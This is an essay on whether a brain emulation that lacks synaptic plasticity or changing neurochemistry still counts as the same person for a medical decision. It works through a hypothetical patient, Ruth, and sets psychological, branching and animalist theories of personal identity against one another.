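# Whether a Brain Emulation That Does Not Change as a Brain Does Is Still the Same Person for Decisions

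## Brain emulation and the ways it can fail to change as a brain does

A whole brain emulation would be a working software copy of one particular brain. Technicians would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should think and act much as the scanned person would. People outside the field usually call this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the field's standard technical account, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford.

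A living brain changes as it works. A conversation or a bad night's sleep strengthens some synapses (the contacts between neurons) and weakens others, and the brain's chemistry varies with mood, stress and the time of day. An emulation could leave these changes out, and it is unclear whether it would then still count as the same person when a decision depends on the answer.

Suppose researchers scan the brain of a woman named Ruth on a Monday. By Friday she must decide whether to have spinal surgery that would probably end years of pain but carries a small chance of killing her. Suppose also that the scan leaves her unharmed, although Sandberg and Bostrom thought this much harder than destructive scanning, in which a machine takes the brain apart. Ruth goes on living through the week, and there is now also an emulation of her as she was on Monday.

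### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing that machine's low-level operations in software. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that copies a system's internal causal dynamics at some level of detail, and "simulation" for one that copies only the outward results. The March 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a game emulator with a weather model. A laptop can run an old Nintendo 64 game faithfully because the emulator recreates the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware. A weather model gives a decent forecast for next week but becomes unreliable further out, because its approximations are coarser than the atmosphere.

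Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction formally. Write s for the complete state of a system, I for its input and O for its output. The system follows two rules:

s(t+1) = f(I, s(t)) and O(t) = g(s(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

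The definition is too strict for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two runs that start with a minute difference will then drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets it behaves in a way the original could have behaved. If Ruth is close to undecided, even a flawless emulation might give the opposite answer on Friday, so a single mismatch would be weak evidence of a flaw.

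*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. When a user asks about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

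Good outward behaviour can therefore come from the wrong machinery, as a recent dispute over a virtual fruit fly shows. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds at a time, after which a few hand-picked neurons passed commands such as "turn left" to a body model that could already walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Two weeks later a team at the University of Washington trained a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Eon's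 technical write-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful and describes the fly as a work in progress.

Fluent speech could make a human emulation look more faithful than it is, as the ready-made body did for the fly. Talking like Ruth is some evidence that an emulation is faithful to her, but it is weak evidence of how she would decide about something new. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that validating any brain emulation requires comparing internal states as well as behaviour, and that a model without an individual's own memories or synaptic weights is a generic model.

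### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out successive levels of success criteria for brain emulation. The lowest levels are collections of data: an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b), and a database that combines them (2). At level 3, the model runs and produces activity that brains in general produce, such as slow-wave sleep. Level 6b requires the same kind of conscious experience the original brain would have had. The other four criteria bear more directly on decisions.

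Level 4, the "species generic" emulation, must show the full range of human behaviour, the full human capacity to learn, and long-term adaptation. A model could meet this standard without resembling any particular person.

Level 5 adds requirements about the individual. The emulation's activity must be more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. This comparative test is fairly lenient. An emulation that stopped changing on Monday might still resemble Ruth more than anyone else ten years later, when she had changed her mind about many things.

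To reach level 6a, an emulation must be able to fill a social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, it passes a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original person cannot tell whether the answers come from her or from the emulation.

Level 6c, personal identity, requires the emulation to be a true continuation of the original mind, either numerically the same person or a surviving continuer of that person. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the original could rationally care about the emulation's future in the self-interested way that people care about their own. They remark that even an exact material copy of a brain, which seems to meet every other criterion on the list, might not meet this one. If so, restoring every missing synaptic change would not be enough to settle whether an emulation meets 6c.

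Sandberg and Bostrom say that the relation of 6a, 6b and 6c to levels 4 and 5 is not obvious, although the numbering suggests that each level contains the ones below it. An emulation that cannot learn, for example, might meet 6a but fail level 4. Suppose Ruth's sister talks to one for an hour. It has Monday's memories and temper, and its ongoing neural activity may keep track of the conversation well enough that she notices nothing odd. If so, it meets 6a for that hour. The next morning it has no memory of her visit, and it fails level 4. Criterion 6a sets no minimum length for the test, and an hour in which little needs to be learned is an easy test.

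Engineers have mostly not pursued the question further. Sandberg and Bostrom examine only levels 1 to 5, and Zanichelli and colleagues also do not address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

### A model in three parts

To say exactly what an emulation leaves out, it helps to split the state s into three parts. Let x be fast activity: which neurons are firing now, including whatever the person is holding in mind. Let w be the lasting settings, meaning the wiring, the strengths of the synapses and how readily each neuron fires. Let m be the chemistry, meaning hormones and neuromodulators, the substances such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. In a living brain each part helps to update the others:

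- x(t+1) = F(x, w, m, I)
- w(t+1) = G(x, w, m)
- m(t+1) = H(x, w, m, I)

Every term on the right takes its value at time t, and the input I includes signals from the body as well as the senses.

Suppose that on Tuesday a second surgeon tells Ruth that the risk is higher than she thought. The news changes x at once. It also frightens her, which changes m and affects how she thinks for the next hour and how firmly w records what she heard. When she weighs the operation again on Friday, x depends on a w that the news has changed.

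A scan would capture some of the three parts better than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose the brain's ongoing activity, and perhaps some of its diffusing chemicals, so the emulation would probably wake with amnesia for the moments before the scan. They doubt that this threatens identity, because people who recover from a coma or from near-drowning in cold water are still the same people. The emulation would therefore start with roughly Monday's w and have to rebuild x and part of m.

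**Fixed emulation.** Here the rule for lasting settings becomes w(t+1) = w(t). The neurons fire and nothing they do leaves a permanent mark. Give the emulation and the brain the same starting state and the same input, and their activity agrees exactly at the first step, because both are still using Monday's settings. From the second step it can differ, since the brain's w has begun to move. How soon the gap is large enough to alter a choice is an empirical matter. Meanwhile the emulation is far from frozen. It can follow an argument and compare two risks for as long as its activity holds them. (Temporary changes in a synapse that fade after repeated firing belong with x on this definition. Sandberg and Bostrom reckon they cost one to three extra variables per synapse.)

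The closest existing model to a brain emulation is the fly model behind the Eon demonstration, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 as *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it, fires when it reaches a threshold, then resets. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* lists plasticity, learning and hormonal states among the things missing, so the model has an x, a constant w and no m. The wiring map could not have supplied the missing parts. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that the map does not show how a synapse changes with learning or what a dose of octopamine, an insect neuromodulator, would do. The 2026 review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation as "a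 twin of the wiring", run in a single state.

**Constant-chemistry emulation.** This emulation can learn, but m is fixed or absent. Because m appears in the rule for w, this affects learning too. If the programmers held Ruth's chemistry as it was on a calm Monday morning, the emulation could understand and remember the second surgeon's warning without being frightened by it. Sandberg and Bostrom call modelling all the modulatory interactions "probably crucial", given their effects on mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Yet on their separate scale of detail, changing synapses already appear in a spiking neural network (level 4), while modulation first appears one level further down. An engineer who stopped at the spiking network would get a constant-chemistry emulation more or less by default.

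**Approximate emulation.** The emulation changes with experience, but it uses a substitute for G, such as a textbook learning rule or one averaged over many brains. Any emulation actually built will presumably be approximate to some degree. The softer standard of keeping errors below the noise is less reassuring here because errors in lasting settings accumulate. Suppose the substitute rule pushes a synapse the wrong way by an amount d at every step, while the brain's own noise is random and has a typical size of n per step. After k steps, the error is k × d but the accumulated noise is only about √k × n, so the error exceeds the noise after roughly (n/d)² steps. If d is one hundredth of n, that takes about 10,000 steps. This calculation assumes that nothing pulls the synapse back towards its old value, though in a real brain something may well do so.

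A **reset emulation** has all three rules right, but the operator restores the state saved at the scan at regular intervals. Sandberg and Bostrom already expect the surrounding software to keep backups, so this needs little extra machinery. An operator might do it to stop the emulation's values from drifting. With a daily reset, the emulation can learn about the second surgeon's warning on Tuesday morning and use it that afternoon, but someone has to tell it again on Wednesday.

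A design can combine these departures, as the fly model does. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on separate scales, so a model can score well on one and badly on another. The plasticity scale runs from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes connections. The neuromodulation scale runs from none to interacting systems with feedback, and the learning horizon scale runs from no learning through seconds and days to years. They also propose a checklist for a "minimal brain emulation".

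A proposed "digital twin brain" would stay linked to the living person and take in new measurements as she changed, rather than being reset. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes the proposal in its report on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Ruth's twin would have Tuesday's changes because someone had measured them in Ruth. But microscopy fine enough to show synapses generally needs dead, chemically fixed tissue.

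How much an omission matters depends on what the emulation is for and how long it has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation meant to work faithfully for only a few days could probably leave out the birth of new neurons. Ruth's decision falls within that time. But even for one decision, "the same Ruth" can mean several things, and each requires something different of the emulation.

### Four ways to be the same for a decision

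The most modest use is prediction. The emulation hears on Friday what Ruth has heard and says whether it would have the operation. If Ruth is awake, anyone can compare the answers, but one comparison gives little evidence of accuracy when she is torn. If Ruth's state on Friday gives her a 60% chance of accepting, a perfect emulation with independent noise has the same 60% chance, and the two agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A fair test would compare the probabilities over many runs or many decisions.

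Predicting Ruth's choice is different from having the authority to make it. Suppose she loses consciousness on Thursday and someone has to choose for her. Under the rule of substituted judgement, that person should choose what she would have chosen. The emulation's answer might be excellent evidence of this and still not bind the surgeon. Her husband could be the rightful decision-maker even if he predicts her choice less accurately. If the emulation may choose on Ruth's behalf, its "yes" must be able to count as her consent.

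Self-concern (criterion 6c) matters while Ruth is awake and deciding for herself. She might die on the operating table, and the emulation would carry on. If she has reason to regard its future as her own, she has less to lose from the operation. Suppose she faces a chance p of a loss L, and the emulation's future deserves a fraction c of the concern she has for her own. Her expected loss then falls from p × L to p × (1 − c) × L. If c is 1, she could treat the emulation as survival, and if c is 0, it is no comfort to her, however well it predicts her. Theories of personal identity disagree about whether a future without new lasting memories lowers c, and by how much.

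The last possibility is that the emulation's considered judgement could stand in for Ruth's. She may want to know what she would conclude after months of reading the studies, talking to former patients and working out how much pain she would accept to avoid a small chance of death. A computer that ran the emulation much faster than real time could fit those months in before Friday. The emulation's answer might well contradict what Ruth would say on Friday unaided, so failing to predict her answer need not be a fault here. But the emulation has to reflect as she would have, and months of reflection change a person. A fixed emulation would keep only what it could hold in mind or write down during those months.

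## The view that shared memories, character and values are enough

Many philosophers hold that someone's memories, character and values make her the same person over time. If they are right, an emulation that starts with all of Ruth's psychology has a good claim to be her, whatever it runs on. A fixed emulation might even have a better claim than one that changes, because it never loses anything it started with. Whether it does depends on which psychological relation makes someone the same person.

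### From Locke's memory test to chains of connections

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that personal identity depends on remembering experiences. He claimed that nobody can have committed a crime unless he now remembers committing it. Parfit (1984) objects that people forget things they did, and gives the example that he put on his shirt that morning but cannot remember doing so. His book, *Reasons and Persons*, is the most influential modern defence of a psychological view.

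The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had found a deeper problem in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

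Parfit keeps Locke's idea but changes it in two ways. First, he counts direct connections other than memory, such as the connection between an intention and the act that later carries it out, or the one that holds when a person keeps a belief, a desire or a trait. Second, he lets these connections form a chain, so the general can be the same person as the boy who was flogged, even if he has forgotten the flogging, as long as each day of his life has enough connections to the day before.

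Two stages of a person's life are psychologically connected if there are direct connections between them, and connectedness comes in degrees. Ruth today might have several thousand direct connections to Ruth yesterday, or only one. Two stages are psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of strong connectedness link them. Parfit thinks that nobody can define "strong" precisely, but he offers a threshold. Connectedness is strong if each day carries over at least half as many direct connections as a day does in almost any real person's life. Ruth at seventy may have far fewer direct connections than that to Ruth at forty and still be psychologically continuous with her.

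An old objection is that any appeal to memory is circular. Ruth remembers a walk, rather than merely seeming to, only if she took it, so memory presupposes the identity it is meant to explain. Defenders reply with a wider notion, "quasi-memory". Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right causal way. The definition does not require her to be the person who had the experience.

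The causal condition is still needed, because an apparent memory can be accurate without being a real one. Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but people never recall their last few experiences before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from the companion's story.

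An emulation would get its memories of Ruth's childhood through a scanner and a computer, so whether it is Ruth depends heavily on which causes of memory are acceptable. If only the normal cause is acceptable, the emulation is not Ruth, because the normal cause includes the continued existence of her brain. Parfit prefers to allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He compares the case to artificial eyes that give a blind person visual experiences matching what is in front of him. Even if this were not truly seeing, it would be just as good. The analogy is persuasive for memories and skills, where the value lies in getting things right. It is less clear that it extends to survival, because the dispute is about whether being emulated is just as good as surviving in the ordinary way.

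### Why identity might not be what matters

Parfit's best-known example is a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. People disagree about whether the traveller has made the trip or died. In a second version, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days left, while his replica on Mars can expect another forty years. The two men talk over a video link, and the replica promises to look after the traveller's wife and children and to finish his book.

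Parfit argues that having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even though it seems plain that the traveller is about to die and that the replica is somebody else. Ruth's position on Friday is close to the traveller's, because she faces a risk of death and a copy from a few days earlier will carry on.

The main argument for this view uses a case in which surgeons move the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, and both people wake up with her memories and character. They cannot both be her, because they are two people. But if only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that she had survived, and it is hard to see how a second success could mean that she died. Parfit argues that her relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it is not identity. He concludes that what matters is psychological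 connectedness and continuity, which he calls Relation R, rather than identity.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the ordinary belief by redescribing the case. In his account, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Parfit replied that, before the division, the shared stage already has Relation R to both later lives. Each person therefore has Relation R to the other's future as well as their own, so Relation R can still hold between different people.

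A more general doubt is that there may be undiscovered facts about identity. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that before modern genetics, people could reasonably have thought that where a mother had had several partners, being the father just meant acting and being accepted as the father. The discovery of DNA then supplied a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might do something similar for personal identity, and might show that emulations do not share it. Kent grants that we have no such fact yet, and that perhaps none will ever refute a psychological definition outright. His point is a reason for some doubt about the psychological view, but it does not support any particular rival.

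### Chalmers on surviving an upload

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies Parfit's argument to brain emulation, which Parfit did not discuss, and finds a serious case both for and against the upload being the original person. He assumes that the upload is conscious, which he thinks very likely if it reproduces the brain's causal organisation exactly. Without consciousness, he says, there might be no person there who could be the original.

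The case against surviving an upload starts with a man called Dave, whose brain technicians upload without harming it. The result is BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends because he is Dave. So DigiDave is not Dave, and destroying the original brain can hardly turn him into Dave. On this reasoning, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves a digital twin.

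To argue the opposite case, Chalmers imagines technicians replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months no biological tissue remains. It is hard to believe that replacing 1% of a brain ends a person's life. Anyone who believes it must say whether replacing smaller pieces, down to single neurons, would do so too, and might have to conclude that the ordinary death of brain cells is killing us without our noticing. If Dave survives each replacement, he survives the whole process. The technicians could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which Dave would start to die. In the limit they replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading.

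The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best answer to the first is to treat non-destructive uploading as a kind of division, in which Dave survives as both men without being identical to either. He thinks the best answer to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one stays the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship. He leans towards the view that people survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload.

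Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement do not make it better than scanning and copying at preserving a person. "Gradual" replacement would have to be quick. To finish in 100 days, the devices would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, round the clock. A device also cannot occupy the same spot as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function jumps by tens of microns. If a person can survive billions of those jumps, a single move of a few metres across a room should not kill her. Wiley and Koene argue that any cut-off in speed or distance would be arbitrary and undetectable. They favour the conclusion that people survive both procedures, but their argument shows only that people survive both or neither. A reader who is sure that scanning and copying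 is death could accept every step and conclude that gradual replacement is death too.

All of this reasoning assumes perfect copies, but a circuit with fixed settings does not stay a perfect copy. If the monthly procedure used such circuits, half of Dave's brain would be unable to form lasting memories after 50 months. He and his family would probably notice, whereas Chalmers relies partly on partial uploads saying that everything seems the same. Wiley and Koene deny that their argument is like the paradox of the heap, in which removing single grains of sand seems never to turn a heap into something else. They argue that a heap and a single grain plainly differ, whereas their two procedures produce exactly the same brain. With fixed circuits, each step is still small, but the brain at the end plainly differs from the brain at the start. So even if gradual replacement preserves Dave, it does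 not follow that a fixed emulation of Dave is Dave.

### When Ruth and her emulation both exist

Ruth's case is hard for psychological accounts because the scan leaves her alive. Bernard Williams raised this difficulty in the 1950s by imagining a man named Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert. If the memories were enough to make someone Fawkes, both brothers would be Fawkes, and so they would be the same person as each other, which is absurd. Williams concluded that the memories do not make Charles the same person as Fawkes, even if Robert never acquires them.

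Parfit's psychological criterion includes a condition that there be no rival: a later person is the earlier one only if nobody else is also psychologically continuous with her. Similarly, on "closest continuer" theories, the original person is whichever candidate is most closely related to her. Ruth's emulation could then become Ruth on Friday afternoon because its rival, a woman across town, died in surgery, even though the emulation itself had not changed. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable. Parfit can accept it, since he thinks that identity is unimportant here and the presence of a rival doesn't alter what the emulation remembers or cares about.

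Others accept that identity can branch. Wiley (2023) defends this view, which he shares with the philosopher Michael Cerullo, in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*. He recommends asking about the past instead of the future. On Friday, the woman in hospital and the emulation can each ask who she was on Monday and truthfully answer "Ruth". Neither has to say that she was ever the other. Identity in this sense holds only from a later person to an earlier one, so the absurdity that Williams described does not arise. Wiley and Koene likewise recommend a model in which one mind splits into descendants of equal standing.

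Branching treats the two descendants fairly and explains why the emulation's sense of having been Ruth is not simply a mistake. It helps Ruth less with her decision, because Wiley calls the question of whom you will become "essentially a nonsense question", and on Friday Ruth is asking something very like it. On this view, the emulation was once Monday's Ruth but never Friday's, so Ruth had a second future at the moment of the scan but not afterwards. Parfit's account handles this better, because four days of separation remove few of the connections between Ruth and the emulation. Wiley says that he is keeping the word "identity" for a relation that lacks the logic of identity, so part of his disagreement with Parfit is about words.

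Some defenders of branching compare a person to a text, which can exist in many copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses this distinction between a type and its tokens to deal with legal and moral responsibility. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that Chalmers's defence fails because he does not treat them so. On this comparison, a fixed emulation's lasting settings remain an accurate copy of Ruth as she was on Monday, while Ruth herself keeps changing. That accuracy might matter for keeping a record of her, but it would be a strange reason for a surgeon to listen to the emulation over Ruth.

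### What philosophers and biostasis practitioners believe

Philosophers disagree about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. On Parfit's machine, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those with a psychological view, 67% leaned towards survival and 22% towards death. A later survey reversed the overall order, with 40% for death and 35% for survival.

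Biostasis is the preservation of people, usually just after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, sent a questionnaire to 46 people who work or have worked in the field and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They asked whether an emulation would be a genuine revival that allowed experience to continue. Thirteen respondents mostly or fully expected that it would and three leaned that way, for a total of 73%. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned against and one was unsure. They also asked whether emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and the average estimated probability was 62%.

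The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited it through a biostasis conference and their own contacts. They acknowledge that people who choose such work are likely to be optimistic about it. They also told respondents to imagine an emulation done optimally, so the 73% is not evidence about one that cannot learn.

One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic, "by definition of faithful emulation", while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to find out what it was. If so, the emulation's assurance that it is Ruth is poor evidence, because it mostly reflects what Ruth thought about uploading on Monday. A fixed emulation could not even change its mind about uploading in any lasting way.

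### Thirty years of a fixed emulation

Suppose Ruth's surgery goes well and she lives another thirty years, while someone keeps her fixed emulation running. Suppose also that each year she loses 2% of the scan-day traits she still has, counting memories, beliefs, values and habits all as traits. After 30 years she has kept about 55% of them (0.98^30), while the emulation has kept them all. By this measure, the emulation is more like the Ruth who was scanned than Ruth herself is.

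The 2% is made up, and real losses would be less even, but the pattern would be much the same at any steady rate. Ruth's connectedness with her scan-day self declines, while her continuity with that self is unbroken because each day overlaps heavily with the next. The emulation has complete connectedness with Monday's Ruth, but it cannot recall the morning's conversation or carry out a plan it made then once its activity has moved on. Each of its days connects directly to Monday, but the days barely connect with one another through new experience.

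Whether this breaks the emulation's continuity depends on which connections count. Parfit's list includes beliefs, desires and traits that a person goes on having, and the emulation has the same ones in the afternoon as in the morning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary person has 1,000 connections from one day to the next, of which 900 are persisting traits and old memories and 100 are new memories and intentions. The fixed emulation has the 900, well above the 500 that Parfit's threshold requires. If only the new memories and intentions count, it has none of the 100.

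Parfit does not weight the different psychological connections in a way that would settle whether the fixed emulation is the same person. He says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a "quite different and obnoxious character", which suggests that lasting character should count for a lot. By his criterion, the fixed emulation is therefore probably the same person, as some patients with severe amnesia would be. Readers who find that too generous may prefer accounts based on a living organism or a life story, which are meant to capture what counting connections leaves out.

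A diary would restore some of the missing links. If the emulation writes down a plan in the morning, reads it after lunch and acts on it, the diary has reliably preserved the intention. This could count as a real connection on the versions of the criterion that allow any reliable cause. But the emulation would not remember the morning's experiences as Ruth would. Like the climber, it would know what had happened because somebody had told it. A reset emulation needs the diary only at each reset, since it remembers normally between resets.

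Sandberg and Bostrom mention survivors of near-drowning, who offer some support for the idea that lasting brain structure alone can preserve a person. Wiley adds that neurons stop firing below about 21°C, and that doctors have revived patients whose bodies had cooled to below 14°C. Their brains had been inactive, in one case for an hour. These cases show that a person can survive a pause in brain activity if the structure remains. But the patients began to learn again when they woke, so their cases do not show that the structure could stay the same through thirty years of activity without loss.

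### Which relation matters for which decision

How well an emulation predicts Ruth's decision depends on how closely it resembles her when she decides. On Friday she still has almost all the traits she had on Monday, so the fixed emulation should do well unless her choice depends on something that has happened since. After thirty years, the two share only 55% of her scan-day traits. An emulation that changed normally but lived its own life could do worse. If it also lost 2% a year, independently of her, the two would share only about 30% of the scan-day traits (0.55 × 0.55), plus any new ones they both happened to acquire. Both would probably tend to lose the same traits, so the actual overlap would be higher. Still, an ability to change improves the prediction only if the emulation also learns what Ruth has been through.

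To decide for Ruth while she is unconscious, the emulation must also be like her, but as she was just before she lost consciousness. If she has given up any of the values she held on Monday, an emulation that still holds them is defective in that respect. Likeness alone does not make the emulation's "yes" her consent, because on Thursday she and the emulation are two branches from Monday's Ruth, and neither is a later stage of the other.

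The choice between connectedness and continuity matters most for self-concern. Ruth's concern for the emulation, the fraction c, can lie between 0 and 1. Parfit (1973) argued that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic and has degrees in its nature, though Parfit (1982) concedes that most of us are strongly inclined to expect an all-or-nothing answer. If connectedness with her present self is what counts, c is close to 1 throughout the emulation's future. Ruth might then have reason to care more about the emulation in thirty years than about herself at that age.

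That is hard to accept, and Parfit's own story suggests why. The dying traveller takes comfort in knowing that his replica will bring up his children and finish his book. A fixed emulation could work on the book if it had the drafts, but it would read them each time as if for the first time. It could love Ruth's children as they were on Monday, but at every visit it would have to learn again that they had grown up. If Ruth wants more from the future than a series of moments in which someone like her exists, c should also depend on continuity between those moments and should be well below 1.

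Continuity matters even more when the emulation has to work out what Ruth would conclude after months of reflection, because in April it must still have access to the conclusions it reached in March and the reasons for them.

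## The views that require a living body or a capacity to change

If we judge by memories, beliefs and values, a fixed emulation of Ruth is probably still Ruth. Some philosophers reject that answer, for one of two unrelated reasons. Animalists think that Ruth is a living organism, so no software could be her, however well it learned. Others think that a person is something that develops, which a fixed emulation cannot do. Adding plasticity might satisfy the second group, but it would not satisfy animalists.

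### Ruth as a living organism

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human animal. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Eric Olson, means this literally in *An Argument for Animalism* (2003). On this view, Ruth is the organism in the hospital bed, not something that has that organism as its body or is made of the same matter. Olson allows that gods or angels could be people without being animals. An animalist can likewise accept that Ruth's emulation is a person while denying that it is Ruth.

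Olson argues in *Précis of The Human Animal* (2008) that an organism lasts as long as its biological life continues, meaning the process that takes in new matter, gets rid of waste and fights infection. Mental life is not necessary for this, since Ruth was once an embryo with no psychology and might end her life in a vegetative state. It is not sufficient either. If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of her thinking, into another woman's head, that woman would wake with Ruth's memories, but the surgeons would only have moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a kidney transplant.

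Some animalists think an animal can still exist after it dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), David Mackie and Michael Ayers think that an animal persists as long as its parts stay organised in roughly the way that made it fit for life. On their view a well-preserved biostasis patient still exists, whereas on Olson's she stopped existing when her life ended. An emulation made from a scan of her is not her on either view, because it has neither her life nor the parts of her body.

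On the views that require a living body, plasticity does not affect whether something is Ruth. An emulation that underwent every synaptic change her brain undergoes would still not be the organism that grew from an embryo into Ruth. If Ruth lost the ability to form memories, she would still be Ruth because the same organism would still be alive.

### The thinking-animal argument

Olson's main argument has three premises. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

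1. There is a human animal in Ruth's bed.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ruth is the only thinking being in the bed.

Therefore Ruth is that animal. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Anyone who denies that there is an animal in the bed must also deny that there are any organisms. A few philosophers do, including those who hold that nothing can survive gaining or losing a part, as an animal would have to when it eats. But most rivals to animalism also imply that animals exist. Ruth can't be a person whom an animal constitutes, or a temporal stretch of an animal's life, unless there is an animal.

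Sydney Shoemaker denies that the animal thinks. Mental states have typical effects, as pain makes its owner wince, and he argues that these effects must occur in the same being that had the state. If Ruth's cerebrum is moved to another head, her beliefs and pains will have their effects in that body, so the thinker must have moved too. Since no animal moved, he concludes that no animal was ever the thinker. A serious drawback of this view is that an organism with a healthy human brain and an education would be no more able to think than a tree, and neither would a dog.

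The remaining option is that there are two thinkers in the bed, Ruth and an animal. Olson finds this hard to believe, and argues that Ruth could never know which of the two she was, because the animal would have the same grounds for believing it was the person. Lynne Rudder Baker replies that the animal has self-conscious thoughts only because it makes up a person, much as a block of marble is ugly only because it makes up an ugly statue. Harold Noonan replies that the word "I" refers to the person even when the animal says it, so the animal makes no mistake. David Hershenov, in *Animals, Persons and Bioethics*, objects that Noonan's reply would make informed consent, advance directives and substituted judgement impossible for the human animal. That would be a problem in Ruth's case, because the surgeon will be operating on the animal.

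One weakness of the argument is that the same three steps would prove that Ruth is her head, or her brain, or everything above her waist. Her head, for example, is also in the bed and also seems to think. Peter van Inwagen's theory of composition would block this, because it holds that only living organisms have parts and that, strictly speaking, there are no heads. Olson admits that this reply will persuade only people who already accept the theory. So the argument is stronger as an objection to a separate psychological person than as evidence that Ruth is the whole animal.

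In a harder case from Mark Johnston, Ruth's cerebrum sits in a dish halfway through the transplant, alive and conscious. It seems to be a person, but animalists say that Ruth is the body left on the table without a cerebrum. They then seem to have to say that the surgeons created a new person by cutting away tissue, and will destroy that person by giving the cerebrum a body again. Both claims are very hard to accept. Most people would probably think that Ruth is in the dish, and a conscious cerebrum in a dish is about as close as biology comes to an emulation.

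Even if Ruth survives as the cerebrum in the dish, it takes further argument to show that she could survive as an emulation, because the cerebrum is a living piece of her and the emulation contains no piece of her. Someone could reject animalism because of Johnston's case, decide that Ruth is her brain, and still deny that any emulation is Ruth.

### Why a scan would leave Ruth behind

Olson argues more generally in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that Ruth is a material thing of some kind, and that material things can replace all their matter gradually, as living bodies do, but cannot survive replacing it all at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, and scanning a brain likewise sends only a message.

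If he is right, the speed of replacement matters, which Wiley and Koene deny. But gradual replacement would not turn an animal into a machine either. Olson thinks that an animal cannot have inorganic parts, so when a surgeon fits an artificial leg, the animal gets smaller and has something attached to it. By the same reasoning, someone whose brain tissue was replaced with circuits month by month would end up as a smaller animal with a computer in its skull.

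One way out is to deny that Ruth is a material thing. Many enthusiasts for uploading say that a person is a pattern. The magazine Nautilus describes one version, "patternism", which holds that the mind is the algorithm the brain implements. Olson replies that patterns do not change. If people rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the square arrangement does not itself become circular. Ruth does change, if only by falling asleep, so she is not a pattern.

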